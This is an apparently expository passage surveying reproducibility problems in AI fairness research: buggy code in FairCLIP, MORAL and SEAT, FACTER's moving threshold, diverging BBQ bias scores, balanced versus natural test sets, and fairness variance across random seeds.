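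The rerun by Bakker and colleagues is good evidence that FairCLIP's published advantage is not dependable, but weaker evidence that FairCLIP does harm. They did only three runs per model, and the results on a larger version of CLIP were mixed, with FairCLIP's AUC behind on race and gender, level on ethnicity and ahead on language. They also sent their preliminary results to the original authors but got no reply, so nobody has explained the reversal.

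### MORAL: faulty code and a claim that held

MORAL's released code had at least as many faults as FairCLIP's. The method trains a separate model to rank the pairs of each type. It then builds a single ranking one place at a time. At each place it takes the top remaining pair from whichever list brings the mix of types closest to the target $\pi$, which should be the mix of types among the links in the original network.

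The code computed this target by counting people instead of pairs. In a network of 50 women and 50 men, counting people always gives one half each, no matter how many of the friendships are between women and men. The result therefore doesn't reflect how common mixed friendships are, which is the information the method needs.

Oldenburg and colleagues found other faults. The merging step put raw counts into a formula that needs proportions. The code for demographic parity grouped pairs by one person's attribute, when it should have checked whether the two people belonged to the same group. For two of the six datasets, the paper's text, its tables and the code were inconsistent about whether the protected attribute was gender or region.

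After correcting all this, they ran everything with three training seeds. The results confirmed the claim that MORAL greatly reduces unequal exposure in the ranking, as measured by NDKL, while its precision stays competitive. MORAL had the lowest or tied for lowest NDKL on all six datasets, between 0.00 and 0.01, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original paper.

The baselines changed far more than MORAL did. These are the precision scores for MORAL and DetConstSort, which also reorders a finished ranking:

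| Dataset | DetConstSort, original | DetConstSort, reproduced | MORAL, original | MORAL, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facebook | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| NBA | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pokec-n | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pokec-z | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the original table, DetConstSort has lower precision than a random ranking on four of the six datasets. In the reproduction, its precision equals MORAL's to two decimals on every dataset. One reason is that Oldenburg and colleagues gave it the output of the same trained models that MORAL uses, so both methods reorder the same scores. MORAL's large lead in precision over DetConstSort disappeared, and its lead in fairness shrank. On Pokec-z, the NDKL scores were 0.23 for DetConstSort and 0.04 for MORAL in the original, and 0.03 and 0.01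 in the reproduction.

MORAL's remaining lead could be an artefact, because its merging step directly minimizes the divergence that NDKL measures. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore added a second metric, AWRF, which has the same target but measures exposure over the whole top 1,000 at once. MORAL's lead was larger on AWRF, at 0.0012 against 0.1160 on Pokec-z (lower is better). They also compared the rankings before and after merging, with the trained models held fixed. Merging cut NDKL by 66.9% on average and AWRF by 92.6%. This before-and-after comparison is the most convincing evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on how well anyone ran a baseline.

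The reproduction covers three of the nine baselines in the original paper, so it does not test how MORAL ranks against the other six. Where the original description was ambiguous, the team chose options that improved the results, which makes the reproduced scores somewhat favourable to MORAL.

Faulty code does not make a paper's claim false, but it means the published numbers no longer support the claim. Someone has to correct the code and run it again to find out whether the claim holds. After this was done, MORAL's claim held but FairCLIP's did not, which nobody could have predicted by reading their repositories.

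### Errors that later papers inherit

Researchers often build on each other's code, so one mistake can affect several papers. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) traced such a case in tests that measure bias in language models. The tests check, for example, whether a model associates men's names more strongly with career words and women's names more strongly with family words. A score of zero means no difference, and a large positive score means a strong stereotype.

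One of these tests, SEAT, puts each word into a simple sentence, such as "This is" followed by the word, and compares the model's representations of whole sentences. May and colleagues published it in 2019 with results for several models, including ELMo, an early language model. ELMo's software takes a list of words as input, but the SEAT code gave it each sentence as a single string, so ELMo processed each character ("T", "h", "i", "s") as a separate word. The program still produced a bias score and showed no error message.

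In the same year, Tan and Celis published a variant that compares the representations of single words. They built it on the SEAT code, and the mistake came with it. A third test, CEAT, appeared in 2021, and its published ELMo scores held up well when Husse and Spitz ran it again. These are the scores for ELMo:

| What the test compares | SEAT, published | SEAT, corrected | Word variant, published | Word variant, corrected | CEAT, published | CEAT, run again |
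|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| European American and African American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.38 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Men's and women's names, with career and family words | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.10 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.43 |

According to the first two papers, ELMo had no gender stereotype about careers, or even a slightly reversed one, while according to the third it had a strong one. This difference came mostly from a programming error rather than from the methods. The corrected scores are nearly the same, at 1.38, 1.41 and 1.43.

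Anyone who had used the faulty scores to evaluate a debiasing method would have started from an untreated model that seemed to have almost no bias. The agreement between the first two papers would also have been misleading, because it looked like independent confirmation but came from shared code. Rerunning the released code would not have exposed the problem, since it would have produced the same wrong numbers. Husse and Spitz found it while building their own version of the tests, which is a reason to reimplement a method even when its code is available.

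The test with flowers and insects is a check with a known answer, since people generally find flowers more pleasant than insects and language models pick this up from text. A score of 0.01 should have raised suspicion about the measurement. A debiasing paper can include the same kind of check by first confirming that its metric detects a bias that everyone agrees is there.

Comments in code can also mislead. The code for another test that Husse and Spitz examined included a comment advising users to turn nouns into adjectives, so that "the spider is love" becomes "the spider is lovable". Following this advice gave a score of 0.41 on the flowers and insects, which was not statistically significant, while the published score was 0.87. The original nouns gave a significant score of 0.63. The published score evidently came from the nouns, although this accounts for only about half of the difference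 between 0.41 and 0.87.

Some discrepancies remained unexplained. For GPT-2, the word variant's published score on a test about mental and physical illness was 0.77, but Husse and Spitz got −0.90. The ELMo error affected only the code for ELMo, so it cannot be the cause. Husse and Spitz could attribute the difference only to the sentence templates or to the version of GPT-2.

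## Metrics and test sets that differ between papers

Complete and correct code is not enough to make two papers' scores comparable, because papers can calculate a metric of the same name in different ways. A paper can report "NDCG@10" without specifying which items count as right answers, or count "violations" against a threshold that another team would set differently. Some fairness gaps also change with the mix of people in the test set, even when the model stays the same.

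### FACTER's repair loop

*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) proposes a way to stop a language model from basing film recommendations on a user's gender, age or occupation. The model receives a user's viewing history and demographic details, then lists ten titles. Two users with similar histories should get similar recommendations, whatever their demographics.

FACTER leaves the model's parameters alone and edits its prompt. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues reimplemented it for their 2026 reproduction, and on the MovieLens film ratings their version works like this:

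1. Run the model for 1,750 calibration users and give each user's first recommendation a score, $S = d + 0.7\,\Delta$. Here $d$ measures how far the recommended film is from one the user actually went on to rate. $\Delta$ is the largest distance between this recommendation and those for users with similar histories but different demographics. Both distances compare embeddings of the films.
2. Set a threshold $Q$ so that 90% of the calibration scores lie below it.
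3. Go through 750 test users one at a time, and count a violation whenever a score exceeds $Q$.
4. Keep the last 50 violations. If a group and a film feature occur together in at least three of them (women and romance films, say), add an instruction to the prompt to avoid that pairing.
5. After each violation, replace the threshold with $0.95\,Q + 0.05\,S$.

The results come from the third pass through the test users. A recommendation far enough from the user's own taste can exceed the threshold even if $\Delta$ is zero, so violations do not depend on fairness alone.

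### Which films count as relevant

Both studies measured recommendation quality in two ways. Recall@10 is the share of a user's relevant films that appear in the list of ten. NDCG@10 also gives more credit to hits near the top:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}(r)}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}(r)$ is 1 if the film in place $r$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the largest value the sum could have. These are the results on MovieLens with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters:

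| Metric | Untreated, original | Untreated, reproduced | FACTER, original | FACTER, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.458 | 0.035 | 0.445 | 0.029 |
| Recall@10 | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.389 | 0.026 |

FACTER's NDCG fell by a factor of 15 and the untreated model's by a factor of 13. As with FairCLIP's baseline, a mistake in rebuilding the method cannot explain the untreated model's fall, so most of the difference between the studies must come from the protocol. If a later paper ran the untreated model under the new protocol and copied FACTER's score from the original paper, FACTER's NDCG would appear almost 13 times higher than the untreated model's (0.445 against 0.035), although it is slightly lower in both studies.

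One unspecified choice is which films count as relevant. The original paper refers to a single "ground-truth item" per user, and the released code also uses one, but the published scores can't have been calculated that way. With one relevant film, a hit gives a recall of 1 and an NDCG of at most 1, so the average NDCG can't exceed the average recall. The original paper reports an average NDCG of 0.445 and an average recall of 0.389.

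When a user has several relevant films, NDCG can be higher than recall. If a user has ten relevant films and three of them fill the first three places in the list, recall is 0.30 and NDCG is 0.47. FACTER's authors confirmed in correspondence that using several targets would be consistent with their study, but the exact set remained unknown. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues used the next ten films that each user reviewed as targets.

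They suggest that a more permissive definition of relevance could have raised the original scores. A longer list of relevant films is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least if every user had the same number of relevant films and both metrics followed the usual formulas. With 20 relevant films, a recall of 0.389 would require almost eight hits in a list of ten. That many hits would give an NDCG above 0.6 even in the bottom places, but the published figure is 0.445. So the original set was probably not much larger than ten films. With ten, the published recall means about four hits per list, while the reproduction found about one hit in every four lists.

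Title matching is another possible cause. The model writes titles as free text, so a program has to decide which catalogue film each one refers to. The FACTER paper gives no rule for this. The code picks the film with the most similar embedding and accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.65. With this rule, 75.4% of the untreated model's titles on MovieLens matched a film in the catalogue, and the rest could not count as hits. A higher cut-off would accept fewer wrong films but reject more correct titles with unusual wording.

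The two studies' results on Amazon film reviews are even less comparable. The original study used the headings of customers' reviews as the titles to predict, while Miró López-Feliu and colleagues took the product titles from another source. FACTER's NDCG was 0.339 in the original study and 0.003 in the second. The Amazon data contain no demographics, so the procedure assigns each user an invented gender, age and occupation, and any fairness result on these data therefore concerns the method's stability rather than real groups of people.

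### A threshold that moves

Fayyazi and colleagues reported that FACTER cut violations on MovieLens by 95.5%, from 112 to 5. Whether it did depends on the threshold, which their paper describes inconsistently. The text and a figure suggest that the threshold falls over time, but one equation keeps it constant. Step 5 gives a rule that moves the threshold, which a theorem in the paper supports and the code also uses.

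The abstract describes FACTER as tightening its fairness constraints when biased patterns emerge, but the rule in step 5 loosens them. A violation means that $S$ is greater than $Q$, so mixing some of $S$ into $Q$ always raises the threshold, and the number of violations can fall without any change in the recommendations. Suppose $Q$ starts at 1.00 and the model produces ten violations that each score 1.60. The threshold rises to 1.24, and a recommendation that scores 1.20 now passes, although it would have been a violation at the start.

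Miró López-Feliu and colleagues therefore counted FACTER's violations twice, once with the moving threshold and once with the threshold fixed after calibration:

| Data and model | Untreated, fixed threshold | FACTER, moving threshold | FACTER, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Llama 3 | 42.7 | 9.0 | 35.3 |
| MovieLens, Llama 2 | 45.3 | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| MovieLens, Mistral | 39.3 | 7.3 | 37.0 |
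| Amazon, Llama 3 | 107.7 | 3.0 | 110.7 |

With Llama 3 on MovieLens, FACTER cuts violations by 79%, from 42.7 to 9.0, when its threshold can move. With a fixed threshold, it cuts them by 17%, or 7.4 violations, and the standard deviations over three runs are about 6. In two of the four rows, FACTER has more violations than the untreated model under the fixed threshold. In the 79% comparison, only FACTER benefits from a rising threshold. Letting the untreated model's threshold rise by the same rule would show how much of the reduction comes from the rule alone, but the study does not report that count.

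In a version of the task described below, the average score of the violations rose from 1.492 in the first pass to 1.703 in the third, and the fairness part $\Delta$ rose from 0.872 to 1.283. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues take this as evidence that the added instructions do not work, but the evidence is weak because a higher threshold leaves only the most extreme recommendations in the count, which automatically raises the average. The counts under the fixed threshold don't have this problem.

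The original paper and its code also define SNSR, a measure of how much recommendations differ between groups, differently. The paper's formula compares internal model weights, which are unavailable for the models FACTER is meant for, those accessible only through an interface. The code averages the embeddings of each group's recommendations and takes the largest distance between any two groups, skipping groups with fewer than 30 people. Since a group is a combination of gender, age band and occupation, there are 294 possible groups for 750 test users, and only two on MovieLens were large enough. The reproduced SNSR of 0.032 for FACTER, against 0.037 for the untreated model, is therefore the distance between those two groups.

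FACTER looks better when each attribute is considered separately. On MovieLens, it reduced the distance between age groups from 0.143 to 0.088. A fixed instruction not to rely on demographics or stereotypes, without a repair loop, reduced it to 0.104. For occupation, the fixed instruction did better, with a distance of 0.055 compared with FACTER's 0.072.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues caution that their low quality scores do "not invalidate the original findings", because they could not recover the original protocol. They also tried an easier task, in which the model ranks 40 candidate films that include the relevant ones. On this task the untreated model had an NDCG of 0.466 and FACTER 0.438, close to the published 0.458 and 0.445. But a random order would score about 0.25 if ten of the 40 films are relevant, and the team explicitly does not treat the resemblance as an explanation, so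 the published quality scores remain unexplained. The result on violations is firmer, because both counts come from the same runs and differ only in the threshold.

### Balanced and natural test sets

The people in a test set can matter as much as the metric's formula. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li and colleagues compared eight traditional debiasing methods, applied to four kinds of ordinary classifier, with eight methods that put 16 worked examples into a language model's prompt. The six tasks were to predict income and reoffending, each with sex or race as the protected attribute, and credit default, with sex or age. Each result is an average over three runs.

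The traditional methods had smaller fairness gaps than the prompt methods, by 48.3% to 59.6% on average depending on the metric, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model, but repeating the income tasks with four stronger models from 2025 did not change the overall result. Earlier papers had reported good results for the prompt methods, but they used balanced test sets, which do not keep the natural proportions of groups and outcomes.

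The mix affects the demographic parity difference directly. If $b$ is the share of a group with the favourable outcome, $t$ the model's rate of favourable predictions for those people, and $f$ its rate for everyone else in the group, then the group's overall rate is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1) = b\,t + (1-b)\,f.$$

Suppose a model predicts high income for 80% of people who have one and 10% of people who don't, regardless of sex. In the natural data, 30% of the men and 10% of the women have a high income:

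| Test set | Predicted high income, men | Predicted high income, women | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The model makes the same kinds of prediction in both rows, but balancing the test set reduces its demographic parity difference to zero. The equalized odds difference stays at zero because it compares only people with the same true outcome.

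Li and colleagues measured the effect on the two income tasks, which use the Adult census dataset. They drew 512 people for each test set, three times balanced and three times at random. Of the differences between natural and balanced sets mentioned earlier, the 138.4% was for the demographic parity difference and the 36.2% for the average odds difference. The equal opportunity difference was 49.7% larger on the natural sets. Separating the two tasks gives these averages over the eight prompt methods:

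| Fairness gap | Sex, balanced | Sex, natural | Race, balanced | Race, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.162 |
| Average odds difference | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.107 |

The results for sex match the worked example, since the demographic parity difference more than doubles and the other two gaps barely change. For race, all three gaps rise, which the change in mix alone cannot explain.

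The small number of nonwhite high earners probably explains much of the remaining rise. Roughly 15% of the people in Adult are not white, and roughly 15% of those have a high income, so a random sample of 512 contains about 11 such people, compared with 128 in a balanced set. With 11 people, one different prediction changes the group's rate by nine percentage points. Since these gaps are absolute values, random errors in either direction make them larger on average. If a model correctly identified 70% of high earners in both racial groups, chance alone would produce an average equal opportunity difference of about 0.05 on the balanced sets and 0.12 on the natural ones.

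Neither a balanced test set nor one with natural proportions is better for every purpose. An organization that wants to know how often its model will favour each group needs natural proportions, or its demographic parity difference will be wrong. A balanced set of the same size gives a more precise estimate of the gaps between groups among people with the same true outcome.

The choice of test set can also change which method looks best. On the race task, prompts with equally balanced examples had the second largest equal opportunity difference of the eight methods on balanced test sets and the smallest on natural ones. This may be due to chance, because the natural scores are based on so few people. Li and colleagues did not run the traditional methods on balanced sets, where their demographic parity differences would probably shrink as well. The experiment helps explain why earlier papers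 reported small gaps for prompt methods, but it does not show whether the traditional methods would still do better on a balanced test.

### One question set, several bias scores

BBQ, a question set that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is a common test for language models. In one item, a young man and an elderly man are talking in a park, and the question is who has trouble remembering. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is "unknown". BBQ calls such items ambiguous. A disambiguated item adds a sentence that makes one of the two people the right answer.

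Papers compute bias scores from models' answers in different ways. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) name three studies that follow the original formulas and five that define alternatives, and warn that a difference between published scores may therefore reflect the formula rather than the models.

The original score for ambiguous items multiplies the error rate by the model's preference for stereotyped answers. If $S$ is the number of stereotyped answers, $A$ the number of answers that go against the stereotype, and $U$ the number of "unknown" answers, it simplifies to a difference between two shares:

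$$s_{\text{AMB}} = \left(1-\frac{U}{S+A+U}\right)\left(\frac{2S}{S+A}-1\right) = \frac{S-A}{S+A+U}$$

A bias score of zero is ideal, but *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach it either by always answering "unknown" or by dividing its other answers equally between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options.

*BiasFreeBench* (2025), a benchmark for debiasing methods, uses the share of answers that are not stereotyped, $(A+U)/(S+A+U)$, with 100% as the ideal. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, use plain accuracy. Here are all three for two invented models that each answer 100 ambiguous questions:

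| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 40 | 10 |
| Answers against the stereotype | 40 | 0 |
| "Unknown" answers | 20 | 90 |
| Original score (ideal 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| *BiasFreeBench* score (ideal 100%) | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy (ideal 100%) | 20% | 90% |

Model X gets a perfect original score, although it makes an unfounded guess about someone in 80 of 100 cases. Model Y guesses in only ten cases, but always in line with the stereotype. X ranks first on the original score, while Y ranks first on the other two. Real models may not show this reversal. *BiasFreeBench* also reports its results in a form based on the original score, and its main conclusions hold in both forms.

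Even the original formula can be read in two ways. Parrish and colleagues wrote its second factor as $s_{\text{DIS}}$, the symbol for the disambiguated score. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that score's formula applied to the ambiguous answers, which fits the rest of the BBQ paper. A programmer who took the symbol literally would use the score from the disambiguated items instead. For the untreated Qwen2.5-7B model on questions about age, the first reading gives 0.344. The second would give 0.979 × 0.007, or about 0.007, and the bias would seem to disappear.

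The original score also improves when a model answers less often. Li, Song and colleagues tested a debiasing method that removes a "stereotype direction" from the model's internal activations while it runs. Across 28,824 questions, the ambiguous score and the share of questions that the model answered with a person both fell in all 11 categories. On religion, that share dropped from 84.5% to 48.5%, while the ambiguous score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072. Dividing the score by the share gives the preference for stereotyped answers among the questions the model still answered, which rose from about 0.09 to 0.15.

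The disambiguated score leaves out "unknown" answers, so a lower answer rate does not automatically shrink it. It fell in eight of the 11 categories, but some of those scores were already negative and moved further from zero. Only four categories ended up closer to zero. In a separate check on 1,500 disambiguated questions, the method changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown", which is never the right answer to these questions. A paper that reported only the ambiguous score could present this method as a success in every category.

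The effect depends on the model. In all six categories tested on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the same kind of intervention left the ambiguous score unchanged and lowered the disambiguated score. Readers therefore need the answer rate before and after debiasing to interpret a BBQ improvement.

### Evaluations that rank models differently

Results can differ even more between bias evaluations that share no data or formula. Berrayana and colleagues ranked five language models in three ways. They measured accuracy on BBQ, had another language model judge answers to loaded questions such as "How come men are so bad with kids?", and compared the sentiment of texts that differed only in the group mentioned. They used the same list of nationalities throughout and similar numbers of prompts for the last two evaluations.

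The rankings still differed greatly. For nationality, the smaller Llama 3.1 model came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. For gender, Flan-T5-XL, an older model, came first with the judge and last on sentiment.

Some of the disagreement comes from how each evaluation scores caution. In one BBQ item, a British friend is rude to all the guests at a party, and the question is "Who is a rude guest?" The Llama model said the question could not be answered, which BBQ counts as an error. Berrayana and colleagues argue that this answer is defensible, since behaving rudely once does not make someone a rude person. The other two evaluations tend to reward this kind of caution.

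The judge's scores were also inconsistent. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered "They are competitive" and got 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama model called the obsession a complex phenomenon with historical, social and psychological causes and got 5, which counted as biased.

Berrayana and colleagues evaluated five models, which is too few to estimate how often such evaluations disagree. They compared the rankings by eye, without a correlation or a significance test, and their judge, the larger Llama 3.1 model, was also one of the five models evaluated. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using ten evaluation instruments and ten frontier models.

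Differences in evaluation may also explain contradictory findings about what makes models more or less biased. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) notes that published studies disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning increases or reduces bias. It puts nine benchmarks into one framework so that researchers can vary the metric, the question's framing or whether a neutral answer is allowed while holding the content fixed.

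Evaluations can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a model can avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice questions and still write warmer texts about some nationalities than others. Testing a debiasing method on one of these evaluations therefore does not show that it has an advantage on the rest, and a table that combines several evaluations needs to put their results on a common scale.

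*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), which proposes its own debiasing method, ranks eight methods on each metric and averages the ranks. This avoids adding scores with different scales and ideal values, but it ignores the size of the differences. For example, if one of two methods leads by 0.001 on three metrics and trails by 0.2 on a fourth, its average rank is 1.25, which is better than the other method's 1.75.

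## Random seeds and data splits

Two teams can use the same code, metric and test set and still report different fairness gaps, because training a model involves chance. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) studied classifiers for toxic comments, including the language model DeBERTa-L. Across training seeds, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalized odds difference, a measure of the fairness gap, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. If a paper reported one run of the untreated model at 0.30 and one run of a debiasing method at 0.11, the whole improvement could come from the seeds.

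### Three sources of variation

The training seed determines the order in which the model sees the examples, any weights that start at random values, and the effect of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The choice of split determines which people the model learns from. Even for one finished model, the gap also depends on who happens to be in the test set, since the test set is only a sample. If these three act independently, their variances add up:

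$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{split}} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

Researchers often report uncertainty with a bootstrap over the test items. They randomly draw a set of the original size from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the gap, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates $\sigma_{\text{test}}$. But every recalculation uses predictions from the same trained model, so the bootstrap doesn't measure how the gap would differ with another training run. A larger test set reduces $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ but not $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

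Publishing the random seed does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* tested 22 mitigation techniques and five baselines and found up to 12.6% variance in fairness between identical training runs with the same seed.

### Why gaps vary more than accuracy

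Suppose a model approves 80% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, and the test set contains 1,000 qualified applicants from one group and 50 from the other. The standard error of the measured gap, which is roughly its typical distance from the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{1000} + \frac{0.16}{50}} \approx 0.058.$$

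A measured gap of up to 11 percentage points in either direction would therefore be unsurprising, even though the true gap is zero. The approval rate for all 1,050 applicants together has a standard error of 0.012, about a fifth of the standard error of the gap.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the group of 50. Adding 1,000 people to the large group would lower the standard error from 0.058 to 0.057, while adding 50 to the small group would lower it to 0.042. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be 0.018. Even if the 1,050 applicants were split evenly, the gap would have twice the standard error of the overall rate, because it is the difference between two rates, each estimated from half the data.

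Many papers report the difference between the highest and lowest of several group rates, which tends to be larger by chance alone when people are divided into more groups. If six groups of 400 people all have a true rate of 80%, each measured rate has a standard error of two points, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest is about five points. With two such groups, it is about 2.3 points.

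These calculations concern the sampling of test items, but small groups also magnify differences between training runs. Imagine two models that each make 105 errors on 1,000 people from one group and 50 from another:

| | Errors in the large group | Errors in the small group | Overall accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 100 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 90% | 0 points |
| Run 2 | 90 (9%) | 15 (30%) | 90% | 21 points |

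Moving ten errors from one group to the other changes the gap between them by 21 points but leaves accuracy unchanged. Many equally accurate models can err on different people, which researchers call "model multiplicity". A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes training randomness as one of its most arbitrary sources.

Models trained on different random resamples of the same data can disagree about many people. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an experiment with random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Each forest was trained on a different resample. For about 20% of the predictions, the forests split so evenly that the person's outcome was effectively random.

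### Data order

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, trained models on hospital records with different random seeds and found that models with similar overall performance varied substantially in how well they performed for particular patient groups. The researchers found no evidence that a model had to give up overall performance to perform better for a group. They also warned that their samples were small at the intersections of minority groups and fairly rare conditions.

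Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause. Their main task was to predict from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000, and their fairness metric was the average odds difference between women and men. They trained a small neural network 50 times in each of three settings:

1. Both the starting weights and the order of the training data changed from run to run.
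2. Only the starting weights changed.
3. Only the data order changed.

Changing only the data order spread the fairness scores about as widely as changing both the order and the starting weights. Changing only the starting weights had much less effect. The same pattern appeared over the course of training. Each run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data), with a new data order each time, and Ganesh and colleagues recorded the fairness score after every epoch from 100 onwards. These scores had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same sequence of orders but different starting weights, and 0.04 between runs with the same starting weights but different orders. Two other datasets gave similar results.

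The order of the training data matters because the last batches strongly influence the finished model, especially its predictions for small groups. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups formed by sex and income. The share of them whose predictions changed at least once during the later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. Overall accuracy was stable throughout.

Ganesh and colleagues could even control a model's fairness by reordering its training data. They gave fully trained models one more epoch of training, ending with batches that contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This produced fairness scores competitive with those of established debiasing methods. Putting the same data in an order with three low-earning women for each high-earning one made the gap worse than the untreated model's.

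They also propose measuring the variation with less compute by recording the fairness score after each of the later epochs of a single run. The distribution of these scores closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs, with a maximum difference of 0.07 between the two cumulative curves. This method suits models that train for hundreds of epochs, but it is of little use for a large language model fine-tuned for only one or two, because there are too few epochs to compare.

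The same variation makes it easy to select a model that looks fair by chance, for example by checking 50 epochs and reporting the one with the smallest gap. When a search through many models for the least discriminatory one gives a result that depends on chance, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call it "d-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking. The model's apparent fairness may then not carry over to the people it is used on.

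Debiasing methods do not remove the variation. Ganesh and colleagues still found a wide spread when they tested three of them, including one that gives more weight in training to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome. They also cite Sellam and colleagues, who trained BERT from scratch 25 times and found so much variation between seeds that they questioned the value of common mitigation techniques.

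### The speech recognition study

The most detailed recent measurement comes from speech recognition, where *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) compared the effect of the training seed with that of a deliberate design choice. The paper did not test a debiasing method, but the question of whether changing a system has a larger effect than training it again applies to debiasing too.

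Ginjala and colleagues' system, Granite-Speech-2B, converts a recording into audio tokens, from which a language model writes the transcript. They varied how strongly the system compresses the audio, using factors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which correspond to from 168 down to 63 tokens per ten seconds of speech. They expected stronger compression to hurt most where the model already did worst.

The system was fine-tuned on 460 hours of recorded speech in 14 runs. These included five runs covering all five factors with one seed, six runs with different seeds at factor 5, and a complete grid of three factors and three seeds, with some runs belonging to more than one of these sets. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect the results mainly through data order and dropout.

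The main measure was the normalized gap between ethnic groups on Fair-Speech, a test set of 26,471 recordings. If $w_g$ is the word error rate for group $g$ and $W$ the overall rate, then

$$\text{normalized gap} = \frac{\max_g w_g - \min_g w_g}{W}.$$

With an overall error rate of 10%, for example, a normalized gap of 0.30 means that the highest and lowest group error rates differ by three percentage points.

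The three-by-three grid makes it possible to divide the variation between the two causes. If $y_{cs}$ is the gap for compression factor $c$ and seed $s$, $\bar{y}_s$ the average for a seed over the three factors, and $\bar{y}$ the average of all nine runs, the seed's share is

$$\frac{3\sum_s (\bar{y}_s - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_{c,s}(y_{cs} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The share for compression uses the averages for each factor instead. On the main measure, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%. The remaining 6.4% comes from particular combinations of seed and factor. The table also includes a second measure, the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, and Common Voice, another test set:

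| Groups | Measure | Share due to seed | Share due to compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalized gap | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Ethnicity | Ratio | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| Accent (Common Voice) | Normalized gap | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| First language | Ratio | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| Socioeconomic status | Ratio | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Gender | Normalized gap | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | Normalized gap | 4.9% | 90.8% |

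The seed explained 85.3% of the variation for ethnicity, though this fell to 53.2% when the measure was a ratio. Compression explained most of the variation for gender and age, but its effects on those two attributes went in opposite directions, so stronger compression was not consistently less fair.

The 85.3% figure is probably higher than is typical. Ginjala and colleagues chose the main measure before they saw any results, but planned to keep it only if the standard deviation from seeds was at least 1.5 times that from compression. It was 2.82 times as large. Under this rule, they could only keep a measure on which seeds looked important. Their wider comparison is more representative, and in it the standard deviation from seeds was larger than that from compression for 23 of 30 combinations of group attribute and measure.

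Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On clean recordings like those in the training data, the six seeds' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the clean recordings scored worst.

Black speakers had the highest error rate at every compression factor. Their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run, which leaves out variation between seeds, was 1.76 points wide. A range over six runs and a 95% interval are not directly comparable, but assuming normal distributions, they correspond to standard deviations of about 1.8 and 0.45 points. The seed therefore contributed roughly four times as much variation as the sampling of test items.

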